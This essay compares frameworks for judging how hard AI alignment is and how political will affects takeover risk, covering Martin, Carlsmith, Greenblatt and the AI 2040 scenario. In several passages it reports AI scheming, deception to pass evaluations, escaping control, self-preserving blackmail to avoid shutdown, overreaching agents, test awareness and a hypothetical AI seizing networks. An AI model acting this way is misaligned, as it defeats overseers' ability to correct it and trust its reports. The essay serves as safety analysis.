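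That is a weak reason to merge them, because a civilization can change one without the other. Suppose an architecture needs level-3 feedback to do cyber defense safely and level-8 theory to build nanotechnology safely. A world whose treaty stops reckless projects may need only the cyber defense, while a world full of such projects may need the nanotechnology to survive them. The difficulty would then be level 3 in the first world and level 8 in the second, though the facts about machine learning are the same in both. When a commenter raised a related point about the balance between attack and defense, Martin agreed that it mattered, along with geopolitics and how fast technology spreads, but said he was "pretending that everything else is held fixed".

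### The same level for two developers

The developer's conduct matters even when the architecture, tasks and level are fixed. In the 2023 table, Martin lists recklessness among the main risks at level 1 and says RLHF works at level 2 "when done diligently". According to a footnote, the scale measures the difficulty of technical alignment, not the overall difficulty of avoiding catastrophe.

Suppose two companies in a level-2 world each build a superhuman AI to protect a country's computer networks, using the same architecture. The careful company collects human feedback on a wide range of situations, including rare ones where the AI could stop more attacks by taking over machines that don't belong to it. Reviewers give such takeovers low ratings, and because RLHF is enough in this world, the AI learns to respect the limits of its job even in situations the reviewers never saw.

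The careless company wants to launch first. It skips the rare cases and rewards the AI for the number of attacks it prevents. The AI learns that controlling more machines means fewer successful attacks. It takes over the networks it was supposed to protect, then other countries' networks, and resists when people try to take them back. The level is 2 for both companies, and the careless one has every technique the careful one has, but S(p, a) is high for one and low for the other.

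The number of developers matters too. If ten companies build such systems and each independently has a 95 percent chance of doing the work diligently, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Whether a single failure is fatal depends partly on how well the other nine AIs can contain it.

If the careless company's managers had known exactly what the crude target would produce and chosen it to keep up with a rival, Martin wouldn't count the result as an alignment failure. That is consistent, since the AI would be doing what its developers intended. But the damage would be the same, so a low level on the scale is weaker evidence that we're safe than it seems.

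### A steam engine without brakes

Hubinger claims that people are up to the challenge if alignment is no harder than the steam engine. Michael Dickens's *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (January 2026) argues that even then we would probably die unless governments and developers took the risk more seriously. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot left out brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly drove into a wall. Dickens asks us to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing only about pumps, and dying if we get it wrong.

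Dickens describes two ways this could happen with AI. A developer might align a system just short of superintelligence, then scale it up to a point where the old techniques fail. A little tinkering would fix them, but the new system passes its evaluations by deception and escapes before anyone can do it. Or a developer that knows how to align superintelligence might rush its release because it fears a competitor or wants power.

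Commenters disagreed about whether the escape scenario belongs in an easy world. One thought Olah's steam engine stood for a world in which roughly today's techniques keep working all the way to superintelligence, which rules the scenario out. Another read it as a measure of total effort, roughly person-hours, which leaves room for the scenario because a mistake can be fatal even on a problem that takes few person-hours. On Martin's scale, the scenario looks more like level 8, because methods that worked on the weaker system stop working on the stronger one and nobody gets another try.

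The rushed release remains a risk on either reading, because it needs no technical surprise. Dickens argues that it might happen because no leading AI company has credibly shown it would do the right thing when the time came. That supports calling the risk serious, but it doesn't show that a rushed release is likely, and another commenter made the same complaint about the argument as a whole. Even if alignment is easy and the techniques carry over to superintelligence, Dickens's off-the-cuff guess is that the chance of extinction from misalignment is about 10 percent.

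### What has happened since 2024

In September 2024, Martin wrote that nobody had yet seen failures of level 4 or above outside experiments. The closest case came when Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, tested OpenAI's o1-preview. Apollo told the model to put a given goal above everything else. The model reasoned that it should choose a particular strategy during testing so that it would be deployed and could then pursue the goal. Martin thought this mostly resembled level 4, but gave it limited weight because the testers had set out to produce misalignment.

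Deceptive behavior has since turned up in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Some AIs lied to users or got around safeguards. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. The count also includes misbehavior the AI didn't try to hide, and none of the incidents was catastrophic.

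METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has catalogued 44 cases in which AI agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehavior. According to *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), 25 cases involved both overreach and deception, but none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence.

These cases make Martin's statement out of date as it applies to deception, but they don't establish that we are at level 4. At that level, even flawless human feedback isn't enough, and the feedback developers use always has flaws. An AI may lie to a user because we are at level 4, or because we are at level 2 and its developer did a mediocre job. To tell these apart, somebody has to apply the simpler techniques thoroughly and see which failures remain.

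Anthropic has done something like this for a few failures. Jan Leike, who works on alignment there, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that many models in early 2025 would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training examples and other fairly simple interventions aimed at this kind of behavior, and the measured rate fell to essentially zero starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. This is evidence that some alarming failures belong low on the scale. But Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models do.

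Hubinger made a similar point in November 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. His most serious worry about how models generalize was that training them heavily on long-term goals in the real world could lead to catastrophe, and he had earlier put the chance of that at 20 to 25 percent. He wrote that developers had hardly encountered this problem because they hadn't yet done much of that training.

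Good test results are also weaker evidence of alignment when a model can tell that it is being tested. Leike thought this had only a minor effect on Anthropic's progress in 2025. By September 2026, according to Transformer, Apollo had found so much awareness of testing in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it said the model's low rates of misbehavior gave no substantial evidence either way about its alignment. Martin's patient factory scheduler and a well-aligned model would both score well on such tests.

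Level 6 requires looking inside the model instead. The most widely used substitute has been to read the reasoning the model writes out before answering. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company could rely on this method less and less. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he calls Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but says no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

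## Carlsmith's split between the problem and the civilization facing it

On Martin's scale, a treaty or a reckless rival can change how hard alignment is even if no fact about machine learning changes. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith tries to separate the technical facts from what people do about them. The technical facts make up the problem profile, which is "set by Nature" and outside our control, though we are unsure what it is. The competence profile describes how well our civilization would respond to each possible problem profile, and is much more "up to us".

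Carlsmith's problem profile covers questions such as which ways of training an AI lead it by default to scheme, which roughly means hiding its aims while it works toward power. It also covers how much competitiveness developers lose by keeping an AI's reasoning human-readable, and which errors in the training signal cause which kinds of misalignment. Competence includes progress in controlling AIs' motivations, tests for dangerous abilities, and the caution of companies and governments.

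A civilization can avoid failure in two ways. Carlsmith calls the outcome victory if people keep control and get the main benefits of superintelligence, and a "costly non-failure" if they keep control but give up some of those benefits, perhaps by never building superintelligence. So a civilization could avoid failure even on a profile where alignment is impossible, as long as it found this out in time and stopped.

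### A worked example

To get the overall chance of avoiding failure, Carlsmith multiplies the chance of facing each problem profile by the chance of coping with it, then adds up the results:

P(no failure) = Σ P(p) × S(p, a), summed over all problem profiles p

S(p, a) is still the chance that actor a succeeds on problem p, except that success now includes costly non-failure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are only three profiles and two civilizations:

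| Problem profile | Chance of facing it | Ideal civilization succeeds | Actual civilization succeeds | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.200 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.144 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.807 | 0.436 | 0.371 |

The ideal civilization succeeds about 81 percent of the time and the actual one about 44 percent. The medium profile accounts for 54 percent of this gap, the hard profile for 39 percent and the easy profile for 7 percent. The two civilizations' success rates differ by almost the same amount on the medium and hard profiles, so the medium profile contributes more mainly because it is more likely.

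A pessimist about the technical facts would attribute most of the gap to a different profile. If the chances of easy, medium and hard are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, and both civilizations behave as before, the ideal one succeeds about 58 percent of the time and the actual one 12 percent. The hard profile accounts for 83 percent of the difference. Two people can therefore agree about how competent we are and still disagree about which profile is the one where our incompetence would do the most damage.

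On the original figures, a failure by the actual civilization would reveal little about how hard the problem is. The chance that it was facing the hard profile would be 0.294/0.564, or about 52 percent. If the ideal civilization succeeds wherever the actual one does, it would succeed in about two thirds of the cases where the actual one fails.

Carlsmith wants people to raise competence wherever extra effort does the most good, rather than try to be safe on every possible profile. In the example, raising the chance of success on the medium profile by ten percentage points adds four points overall, and the same gain on the hard profile adds three, so the better choice depends on which improvement takes less effort. He warns that people who insist on provably safe AI may neglect less rigorous methods that would help, and that people who plan for a world where any old iPhone can run a misaligned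 superintelligence may end up recommending a very coercive world government. But he also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and complains that many approaches to alignment seem to amount to a plan to die if it is.

### Keeping the frontier inside the safety range

To explain what competence consists of, Carlsmith uses a toy model. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. It has to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" determine whether it can:

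- *Safety progress* extends the range. Researchers can get better at controlling what AIs want, restrict what a rogue AI could do, or give AIs more reason to cooperate.
- *Risk evaluation* is how people find out where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and where the next system would fall. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts, and written arguments that a system is safe.
- *Capability restraint* keeps the frontier from crossing the edge. It can come from a developer's own caution, limits on its computing power, agreements with rivals, laws or public pressure.

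Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some walls have slime on them that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak flashlight for finding it, and they can stand still until they have cleared the way.

The model helps sort the earlier cases. In Dickens's steam-engine argument, the developer whose AI passes its tests by deception fails at risk evaluation, and the developer that rushes its release fails at restraint. Dath ilan relies on restraint more than any country on Earth has tried to. Yudkowsky's civilization with a century of retries hardly needs risk evaluation, because its people can find the limit of the safety range by exceeding it and then going back in time.

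Carlsmith uses the catch-all term "backdrop capacity" for what lies behind these factors, which is how well a civilization functions in general. It covers wealth, education, honest institutions, the quality of public debate, and virtues such as prudence. It also includes much of what makes dath ilan ideal, such as its schools and voting system. Backdrop capacity is therefore hard to use as advice, because a government can't make its population wiser by next year in the way it can commission better safety tests.

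Carlsmith also lists several things the model leaves out. One is that a developer can cause a disaster even when its frontier is within its safety range, as the careless company does in the level-2 example.

### When there are many developers

When there are several developers, each has its own frontier and its own safety range. Suppose we score AI capability from 0 to 10. The leader has built a system at 7 and could safely go to 8, while a rival has built one at 6 but can safely go only to 4. The rival's system then puts the world at risk, even though the most advanced system is safe. If the leader published its safety research and this raised the rival's limit to 6, both would be inside their safety ranges.

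Carlsmith therefore includes collective factors in a civilization's competence, such as public research, shared testing methods, and the norms and laws that constrain everyone. Each developer's fear of falling behind its rivals works against these factors, usually more strongly as the number of developers grows.

In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that such a race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other will. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and perhaps 10 percent if both go slowly.

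Whether you should race then depends on how much you mind your rival winning. Suppose a world order led by your country is worth 1 to you, one led by your rival is worth v, a shared one is worth the average of the two, and extinction is worth 0. If your rival goes slowly, racing is worth 0.5 to you and going slowly is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, so going slowly is better when v is more than one ninth. If your rival races and you would each have an even chance of winning, racing is worth 0.25 + 0.2v and holding back is worth 0.4v, so you race. When v is more than one ninth for both countries, both racing and both going slowly are therefore stable outcomes, and each country's expectation about the other can be self-fulfilling.

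This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, but it requires both countries to believe roughly the same things about the risk. Carlsmith points out that a government that thinks misalignment is a fantasy will race whatever its rival does, and wouldn't want an agreement to slow down. Better risk evaluation could improve restraint by giving that government a reason to change its mind.

### How long an ideal civilization would wait

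The later essay also describes an ideal civilization, though it is ideal only in how it handles restraint. In this civilization, a slowdown applies to all the relevant actors, leaders start and end it rationally, and it has few side effects beyond the delay. The people in this civilization needn't be smarter than we are, and they still get only one critical try.

Carlsmith thinks such a civilization would probably hold back superintelligence for several years, but not indefinitely, because about 0.75 percent of people die each year and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from sources other than AI at about 0.1 percent. If safe superintelligence would end both, another year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than a threshold of 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on what one values. The low end is for someone who cares only about whether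 civilization survives, and the high end is for someone who cares only about the people now alive.

The difference between those thresholds can change the wait by decades. Imagine that the risk from misaligned AI starts at 30 percent and each year of research removes a tenth of what remains. The first year lowers the risk by 3 points, and each later year lowers it by less. A civilization using the 0.75-point threshold would stop waiting after 14 years, and one using the 0.1-point threshold after 33. So even a perfectly coordinated civilization can't decide how careful to be from the technical facts alone.

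In 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that even an ideal slowdown should generally last no more than a few years, considering only the interests of people now alive. Carlsmith would wait longer because he gives a lot of weight to future generations. He also finds it odd that his ideal civilization can stop AI development worldwide but still faces the same risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics as ours. If it handled those dangers as well as it handles AI, it would have even less reason to hurry.

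Our own civilization would probably have less time. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in 8 × log₂ 10 months, or a little over two years. A pause might slow this progress, but AI researchers might speed it up. He guesses that a large coalition could still maintain a pause for at least a few years by controlling chips, which are much easier to monitor than ideas.

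### Who sets the price of readable reasoning

Two of the three facts Carlsmith calls natural fit that label well. Developers choose how to train an AI and how careful to be with the training signal, but they can't choose what a given method or error will produce. The third fact, how much competitiveness a company loses by keeping an AI's reasoning readable, fits less well because it depends on the company having competitors.

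This reasoning is what a model writes out before it answers. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that English isn't very efficient for this, and that some researchers fear competition will push companies toward models that do more of their thinking internally. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had moved in this direction with Astra. The model reportedly uses "recurrent depth", which lets it do more computation before it has to write anything down, so a smaller, cheaper model can do more. OpenAI's Pachocki didn't deny this, but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

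Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. If they did, companies that kept their models' reasoning readable would be at a greater disadvantage. Suppose unreadable reasoning makes a model 30 percent cheaper to run. While every company keeps its reasoning readable, customers pay more, but no company loses business to another. Once one company switches, it can run its model for 30 percent less than the rest. The engineering is the same in both cases, and only the competitors' behavior has changed.

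In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence makes the much broader argument that alignment can't be understood independently of the environment in which AI systems are embedded. One reason is that using AI can change the values people judge it by, which Großmann calls performative target shift. For example, people who deal with AIs every day may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own. Another reason is that a group of aligned systems may not itself be aligned. In one experiment Großmann cites, organizations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethics, although all the models had been trained in the same ethical principles. Großmann concedes that no experiment of this kind has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

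Part of this doesn't apply to Carlsmith, whose aim is narrower than matching human values. He wants AIs that follow instructions safely, even if their motives are otherwise imperfect, and he fears that people will permanently lose control of civilization against their will. Großmann agrees that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. But the example of people growing comfortable with independent AIs is a problem even for the narrower aim. If AIs slowly persuade people to hand over control, it is unclear whether they lost it against their will.

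The paper's argument that alignment isn't solvable supports the idea of a problem profile. Großmann cites proofs that if AI systems can carry out any computation, no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary one is aligned in every situation. This limit is the same for dath ilan as for us, so it fits Carlsmith's label "problem profile" better than any of his own examples. But the proofs concern worst cases, and a civilization needs to check only the systems it builds, and only well enough to survive.

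### Moving competition to the other side

Carlsmith's best reply is to measure how much extra computing power and lost capability readable reasoning involves, without mentioning competitors. OpenAI researchers did this in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), where they trained a family of models of different sizes and compared how easy they were to monitor at the same level of capability. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. The researchers call the extra computing power and slightly lower capability a monitorability tax. They trained each model only once, so the exact size of the tax is uncertain, but it would exist even if OpenAI were the only AI company in the world.

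On this reply, the tax belongs in the problem profile, and rivals' decisions about whether to accept it belong in the competence profile. The loss of competitiveness depends on both. The same distinction answers much of Großmann's objection, because the problem profile can include how AIs behave in each possible environment, individually and in groups, while people determine which environment the AIs end up in.

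This saves the distinction, but the technical facts are still harder to isolate than Carlsmith suggests. OpenAI measured the tax for the methods its researchers had at the time. They also found that asking a model follow-up questions about its work made it easier to monitor, so better methods can lower the tax. Research can also raise it. Looped designs like the one reported in Astra were always possible, but readable reasoning didn't seem to carry a tax relative to them until somebody got one to work. At most, the natural fact is how large the tax would be with the best possible methods, which nobody knows. The tax developers actually face depends on what people have discovered, and therefore on which research they chose to fund.

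The reply also makes it harder to call a problem profile simply easy or hard, because a profile now contains a different answer for each environment and each method. Carlsmith acknowledges that both profiles have many dimensions and that he puts each on a single scale only for simplicity. He says this has a drawback, because a strategy that works on one profile, such as investing heavily in interpretability, may work much less well on another. Two civilizations might even disagree about which of two profiles is harder. In the later essay, he has a similar worry about treating AI capability as one quantity, because he thinks narrow or less independent AIs could provide many of the benefits of superintelligence with less of the danger. A civilization that saw only a choice between going forward and stopping would overlook these AIs.

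His other caveat is that any particular "we" controls only part of what is up to us. A race between AI companies is a failure of competence for humanity as a whole, but a single company that wants to keep its models readable has almost as little control over its rivals' decisions as over the laws of mathematics.

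## Greenblatt's five plans, which vary political will

One dimension of Carlsmith's competence profile is political will, meaning how much cost and delay governments and companies will accept to reduce the risk from AI. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five levels of political will and estimates the chance of an AI takeover at different levels. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on reducing the risks from misaligned AI.

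| Plan | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Take about 10 years, invest heavily in safety, and keep the growth in AI capabilities slow and controlled |
| B | The US government | Secures a lead of 1 to 3 years for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Spends its lead of 2 to 9 months on misalignment and aims for a quick handoff |
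| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Uses limited computing power to get safety research done and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Makes next to no dedicated effort, so the priority is to raise political will |

A handoff is the point when developers turn over most safety research, and eventually most decisions, to AI systems. Greenblatt thinks the handoff in Plan C may be "janky".

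Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, gives Greenblatt's figure for Plan D as about 45 percent. It describes Plan D as roughly today's world, with maybe ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Even Plan A is modest compared with dath ilan, which was ready to wait as long as alignment took.

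### From one in four to thirteen to one

If the risk of takeover under Plan A is 7 percent, the odds of avoiding it are 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1. Under Plan E they are 25 to 75, or 1 to 3. Moving from E to A therefore multiplies the odds by about 40. Moving from E to D multiplies them by 3.7, and moving from D to A multiplies them by a further 11.

The two steps are much closer in size when measured in percentage points, with the first removing 30 points of risk and the second removing 38. The odds of survival rise steeply as risk approaches zero, so halving a 14 percent risk more than doubles the odds but removes only 7 points. Points are the better guide for someone deciding where to work, because removing a point of risk matters equally whatever the starting risk.

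Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. By July 2026 he put its risk at about 19 percent, while his estimate for Plan D stayed at about 45 percent. The odds of a good outcome under A are now only 3.5 times those under D. If his figure for E is still 75 percent, the odds under A are about 13 times those under E, down from 40 times, and moving from E to D now removes more risk than moving from D to A. The CeSIA essay adds that the larger reduction would require a near-ideal Plan A. Greenblatt may therefore have revised his estimate because he pictures a less perfect agreement, not because of news about AI.

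Each of these percentages is also an average over everything Greenblatt is unsure of about the technical problem. Greenblatt gives only the totals, without Carlsmith's breakdown by problem profile. One way to recover a breakdown is to assume that the outcome depends only on whether there is enough will for the problem people turn out to face, and that more will never hurts. His original figures would then mean:

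- a 25 percent chance that alignment is so easy that even Plan E works
- a 30 percent chance that it takes Plan D
- a 38 percent chance that it takes something better than D, up to Plan A
- a 7 percent chance that Plan A fails too

On this reading, political will determines the outcome in 68 percent of cases. With the newer figure for Plan A, that falls to 56 percent.

The factor of 40 reflects one person's beliefs about the technology, and someone with other beliefs could get a very different range from the same five plans. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. How much the lab lowers risk by doing more safety research depends heavily on how productive that research is. In the baseline, raising the share for safety from 5 to 14.5 percent,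 by giving customers less, lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 percent to 58. The same change lowers it from 98 percent to 97 if safety research is only a quarter as productive, and from 51 percent to 31 if it is one and a half times as productive.

### What one forecaster's numbers are worth

Greenblatt's figures are judgments, not measurements. The blogger thezvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt was the second most accurate AI forecaster of 2025 among 413 entries. That record should give some weight to his predictions of what AI will be able to do next year. It gives less weight to these figures because, unlike forecasts in a yearly contest, they can't all be checked against outcomes. At most one level of political will can occur, so nobody will find out what would have happened at the others.

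His overall estimate isn't much of a check either. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *顶级AI安全专家：2040年前，AI失控概率高达40%*, reports that he puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at 35 to 40 percent. An overall estimate should average the risk at each level of political will, weighted by how likely that level is. His is below his figure for Plan D, which might mean that he sees a decent chance of doing better than Plan D, or only that he thinks dangerous enough AI could arrive after 2040.

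Judgments like these can look more certain once other people build on them. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and notes that Greenblatt gives the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The two figures may not be independent, because the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Greenblatt as an author of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. That scenario, also called Plan A, is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. Gan acknowledges relying on "risk judgments" and also runs the model with 25 percent. In that version, spending heavily on safety early cuts the risk to 14 percent, compared with 51 percent in the baseline. But the model assumes the 75 percent figure, so its results can't support that figure.

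### Do the plans change only the actor?

The range from 7 to 75 percent measures the effect of conduct only if the plans change the actor, a, and not the problem, p. Gan's model keeps the two separate because, before safety research is taken into account, an AI at a given level of capability is equally dangerous however the lab got there. Some of the danger builds up with every month a lab spends at a given level, and some comes with each step up to a stronger system. Safety knowledge scales both down. If the lab halves the share of its computing power that goes to capability research, it reaches the final level about four months later. By then it has learned more about safety, but it has also been exposed to dangerous systems for longer.

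The technical problem probably differs across Greenblatt's plans. A project with ten years can choose an architecture whose reasoning people can read, while a company with a lead of a few months will probably build on whatever design is leading at the time. The tasks differ too. Under Plans C and D, developers have to hand over to AIs quickly and hope that the AIs are trustworthy enough to carry on. Under Plan A, people have time to do more of the work themselves, or at least to check the AIs' work for longer before relying on it. In Martin's terms, both the architecture and the tasks have changed, so Plan A reduces risk partly by giving developers an easier technical problem. That reduction is still due to conduct, because governments' choices made the problem easier, but it means the 7 percent and 75 percent figures are not risk estimates for the same technical problem.

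More time can't be the full explanation either. In Gan's baseline, ordinary safety research halves all later danger about every eight months. Ten years of this research before anyone builds a dangerous system would halve the danger fifteen times and leave almost no risk. This stretches the model far beyond the delays it was made for, but it shows that Greenblatt must expect something to go wrong that time alone doesn't fix. For example, research might run into diminishing returns, or some developers might evade the agreement.

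The comparison can also be skewed because a risk estimate for Plan A describes the worlds where governments adopt it, and alignment may be harder or easier in those worlds than in general. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and frightening incidents are more common in hard worlds, so governments adopt Plan A in 30 percent of hard worlds but only 10 percent of easy ones. Three quarters of the worlds with Plan A are then hard. If the plan fails 9 percent of the time in hard worlds and 1 percent in easy ones, the risk under Plan A is 7 percent. If somebody could bring about Plan A regardless of how hard alignment was, the risk would be 5 percent. The bias could also run the other way, if the AIs that misbehave openly enough to frighten governments are the easiest to fix.

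### Why work on the worse plans

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go to Plans C and D, even though he thinks Plan A is much safer. He stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders.

Greenblatt's argument depends on how likely each level of political will is, as well as how dangerous it is. Each plan adds its probability times its risk to the overall chance of takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan D has a 50 percent chance of happening and Plan A has a 5 percent chance. With his original risk figures, Plan D contributes 22.5 percentage points and Plan A contributes 0.35. Research that removed a tenth of the risk under Plan D would lower the total by 2.25 points, while research that did the same under Plan A would lower it by only 0.035. Plan E is more dangerous than Plan D, but almost nobody would be in a position to use the research, so the advice for that case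 is to raise political will.

Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris gives a reason to think that modest efforts inside companies could achieve a lot. In a remark quoted in the CeSIA essay, he says that five years ago he thought solving misalignment would take a fundamental insight. He now thinks that a list of about 40 things, none of them apparently that hard, would probably take care of much of the problem. But he has also become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies have "the time/appetite" to do. If he is right, much of the remaining risk under Plan D comes from companies leaving these things undone. It isn't clear how capable AIs could become before the list stopped being enough, though, and the essay acknowledges that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence robustly.

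*The current bottleneck is political will* mainly criticizes Greenblatt's framework for treating political will as fixed, when people could be working to change it. The criticism is a little unfair, given his advice for Plan E, but it does apply to the calculation above, which takes the probability of each plan as given. If Plan D still has a 50 percent chance, lowering the risk within Plan D by one percentage point lowers the total risk by half a point. Shifting one percentage point of probability from D to A lowers the total by 0.38 points on the original figures and 0.26 on the newer ones. Advocacy is therefore the better choice only if making Plan A one point likelier is easier than cutting the risk within Plan D by about three quarters of a point, or about half a point on the newer figures. Greenblatt's loss of confidence in Plan A weakens the case for advocacy.

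The essay's evidence on how easily people can raise political will is mixed. By its count, 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Only about three have gone much further, including two senators who introduced a bill to require testing of frontier systems before deployment. In a study of doorstep conversations cited in the essay, ten minutes of talk shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small amount. The author takes this as a reason to repeat the message many times, and wants at least as many people working on advocacy as on governance research. In the United States, researchers outnumber advocates by about 3.6 to 1. A skeptic could take the same study as a reason to work on Plan D rather than on persuading governments.

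The two sides are closer than they sound, because political will can rise without jumping from Plan D to Plan A. It also rises when a company's leaders move from Plan D to Plan C by deciding to use their whole lead for safety. By the essay's estimate, the beliefs of 100 to 1,000 people will determine how much political will there is across governments and other institutions. Getting one company from D to C means persuading far fewer people, and some of the people who would have to do it already work there.

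## AI 2040: Plan A, in which one government decides wisely

Greenblatt's Plan A assumed strong cooperation between governments. On July 9, 2026, he and five co-authors published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* through the AI Futures Project to show, year by year, how that cooperation could begin and what governments could do with the extra time. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived around 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the lead author, Thomas Larsen, wants the transition to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

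### One wise government among ordinary ones

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't a listed author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals "still have to behave in believable ways". That includes trying to thwart America when doing so benefits them. *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends the American decisions and tries to predict everything else.

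Dath ilan has one government and no foreign rivals, so once its leaders decide to wait, everyone waits. A wise America has to offer China a deal that China would accept for its own reasons and couldn't gain much by breaking. In the story, China accepts because it also fears rogue AI and social upheaval, and because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

Realistic rivals also limit how long America can wait. Alexander's biggest worry about going too slowly is that the deal would collapse. The START nuclear treaties lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the Iran nuclear deal lasted only about two years. China might also have hidden about 1.5 percent of its chips, though AI 2040: Plan A estimates that it would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and eventually a few scattered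 supercomputers might be enough to build dangerous AI. So even a wise American government has only a decade or two.

AI 2040: Plan A is more useful as advice than a story about a wise civilization would be, because voters could in principle elect a president who offers China this deal, while nobody can make a whole civilization wise. If the scenario is right about how other countries would respond, most of the difference between its world and ours is the conduct of one government. People in that world are no more intelligent than we are, and they can't retry after a fatal mistake either.

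### From an agreement to superintelligence

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes the scenario year by year. In 2029 the president proposes the deal, and all new training runs stop while each country declares its chips and admits the other's inspectors. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power. Development restarts in 2030, but developers have to publish almost all their research. Governments also steer them toward bigger data centers rather than better algorithms, because if the deal collapses, each side can destroy the other's new data centers but can't take back an algorithm.

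Publishing research would help with alignment because outside experts could see how developers trained each AI and which goals they were trying to give it. As the subtitle of *total research transparency would be nice* says, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Companies could also copy one another's safety methods, and each government could check that the other's developers were following agreed rules.

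Publication also spreads dangerous discoveries. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather ban researchers from sharing their advances, because an efficient enough algorithm could make superintelligence possible on modest hardware, and controlling giant data centers would then do little good. Another commenter replied that under such a ban the American and Chinese governments would both know the algorithm and could both use it secretly. "AI 2040: Plan A" also argues that companies will spend less on finding better algorithms if they have to give the results away. That probably wouldn't slow progress enough by itself, since a company can still profit from being first. According to a commenter, Romeo Dean, a co-author, has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

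In the plan, AIs match top human experts in every field in 2035, and governments stop developers from making them more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, describes the alignment work in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Developers begin by containing and monitoring AIs they don't yet trust. They then change how they train the AIs, look inside them to see what changed, and try again, until the AIs are honest and cooperative as far as anyone can tell.

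Kokotajlo calls such AIs "non-robustly virtuous". Researchers might be able to write a textbook on how training gave an AI its concept of honesty and made it act on that concept, but they couldn't prove that the AI would stay honest in untested situations or that any AI it built would be honest. Vast numbers of these AIs would therefore look for designs that people can prove things about. In 2040, once people trust the results, they begin handing authority to AIs and cautiously move on to superintelligence. If the research hasn't succeeded by then, the pause continues. Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs said they needed that long.

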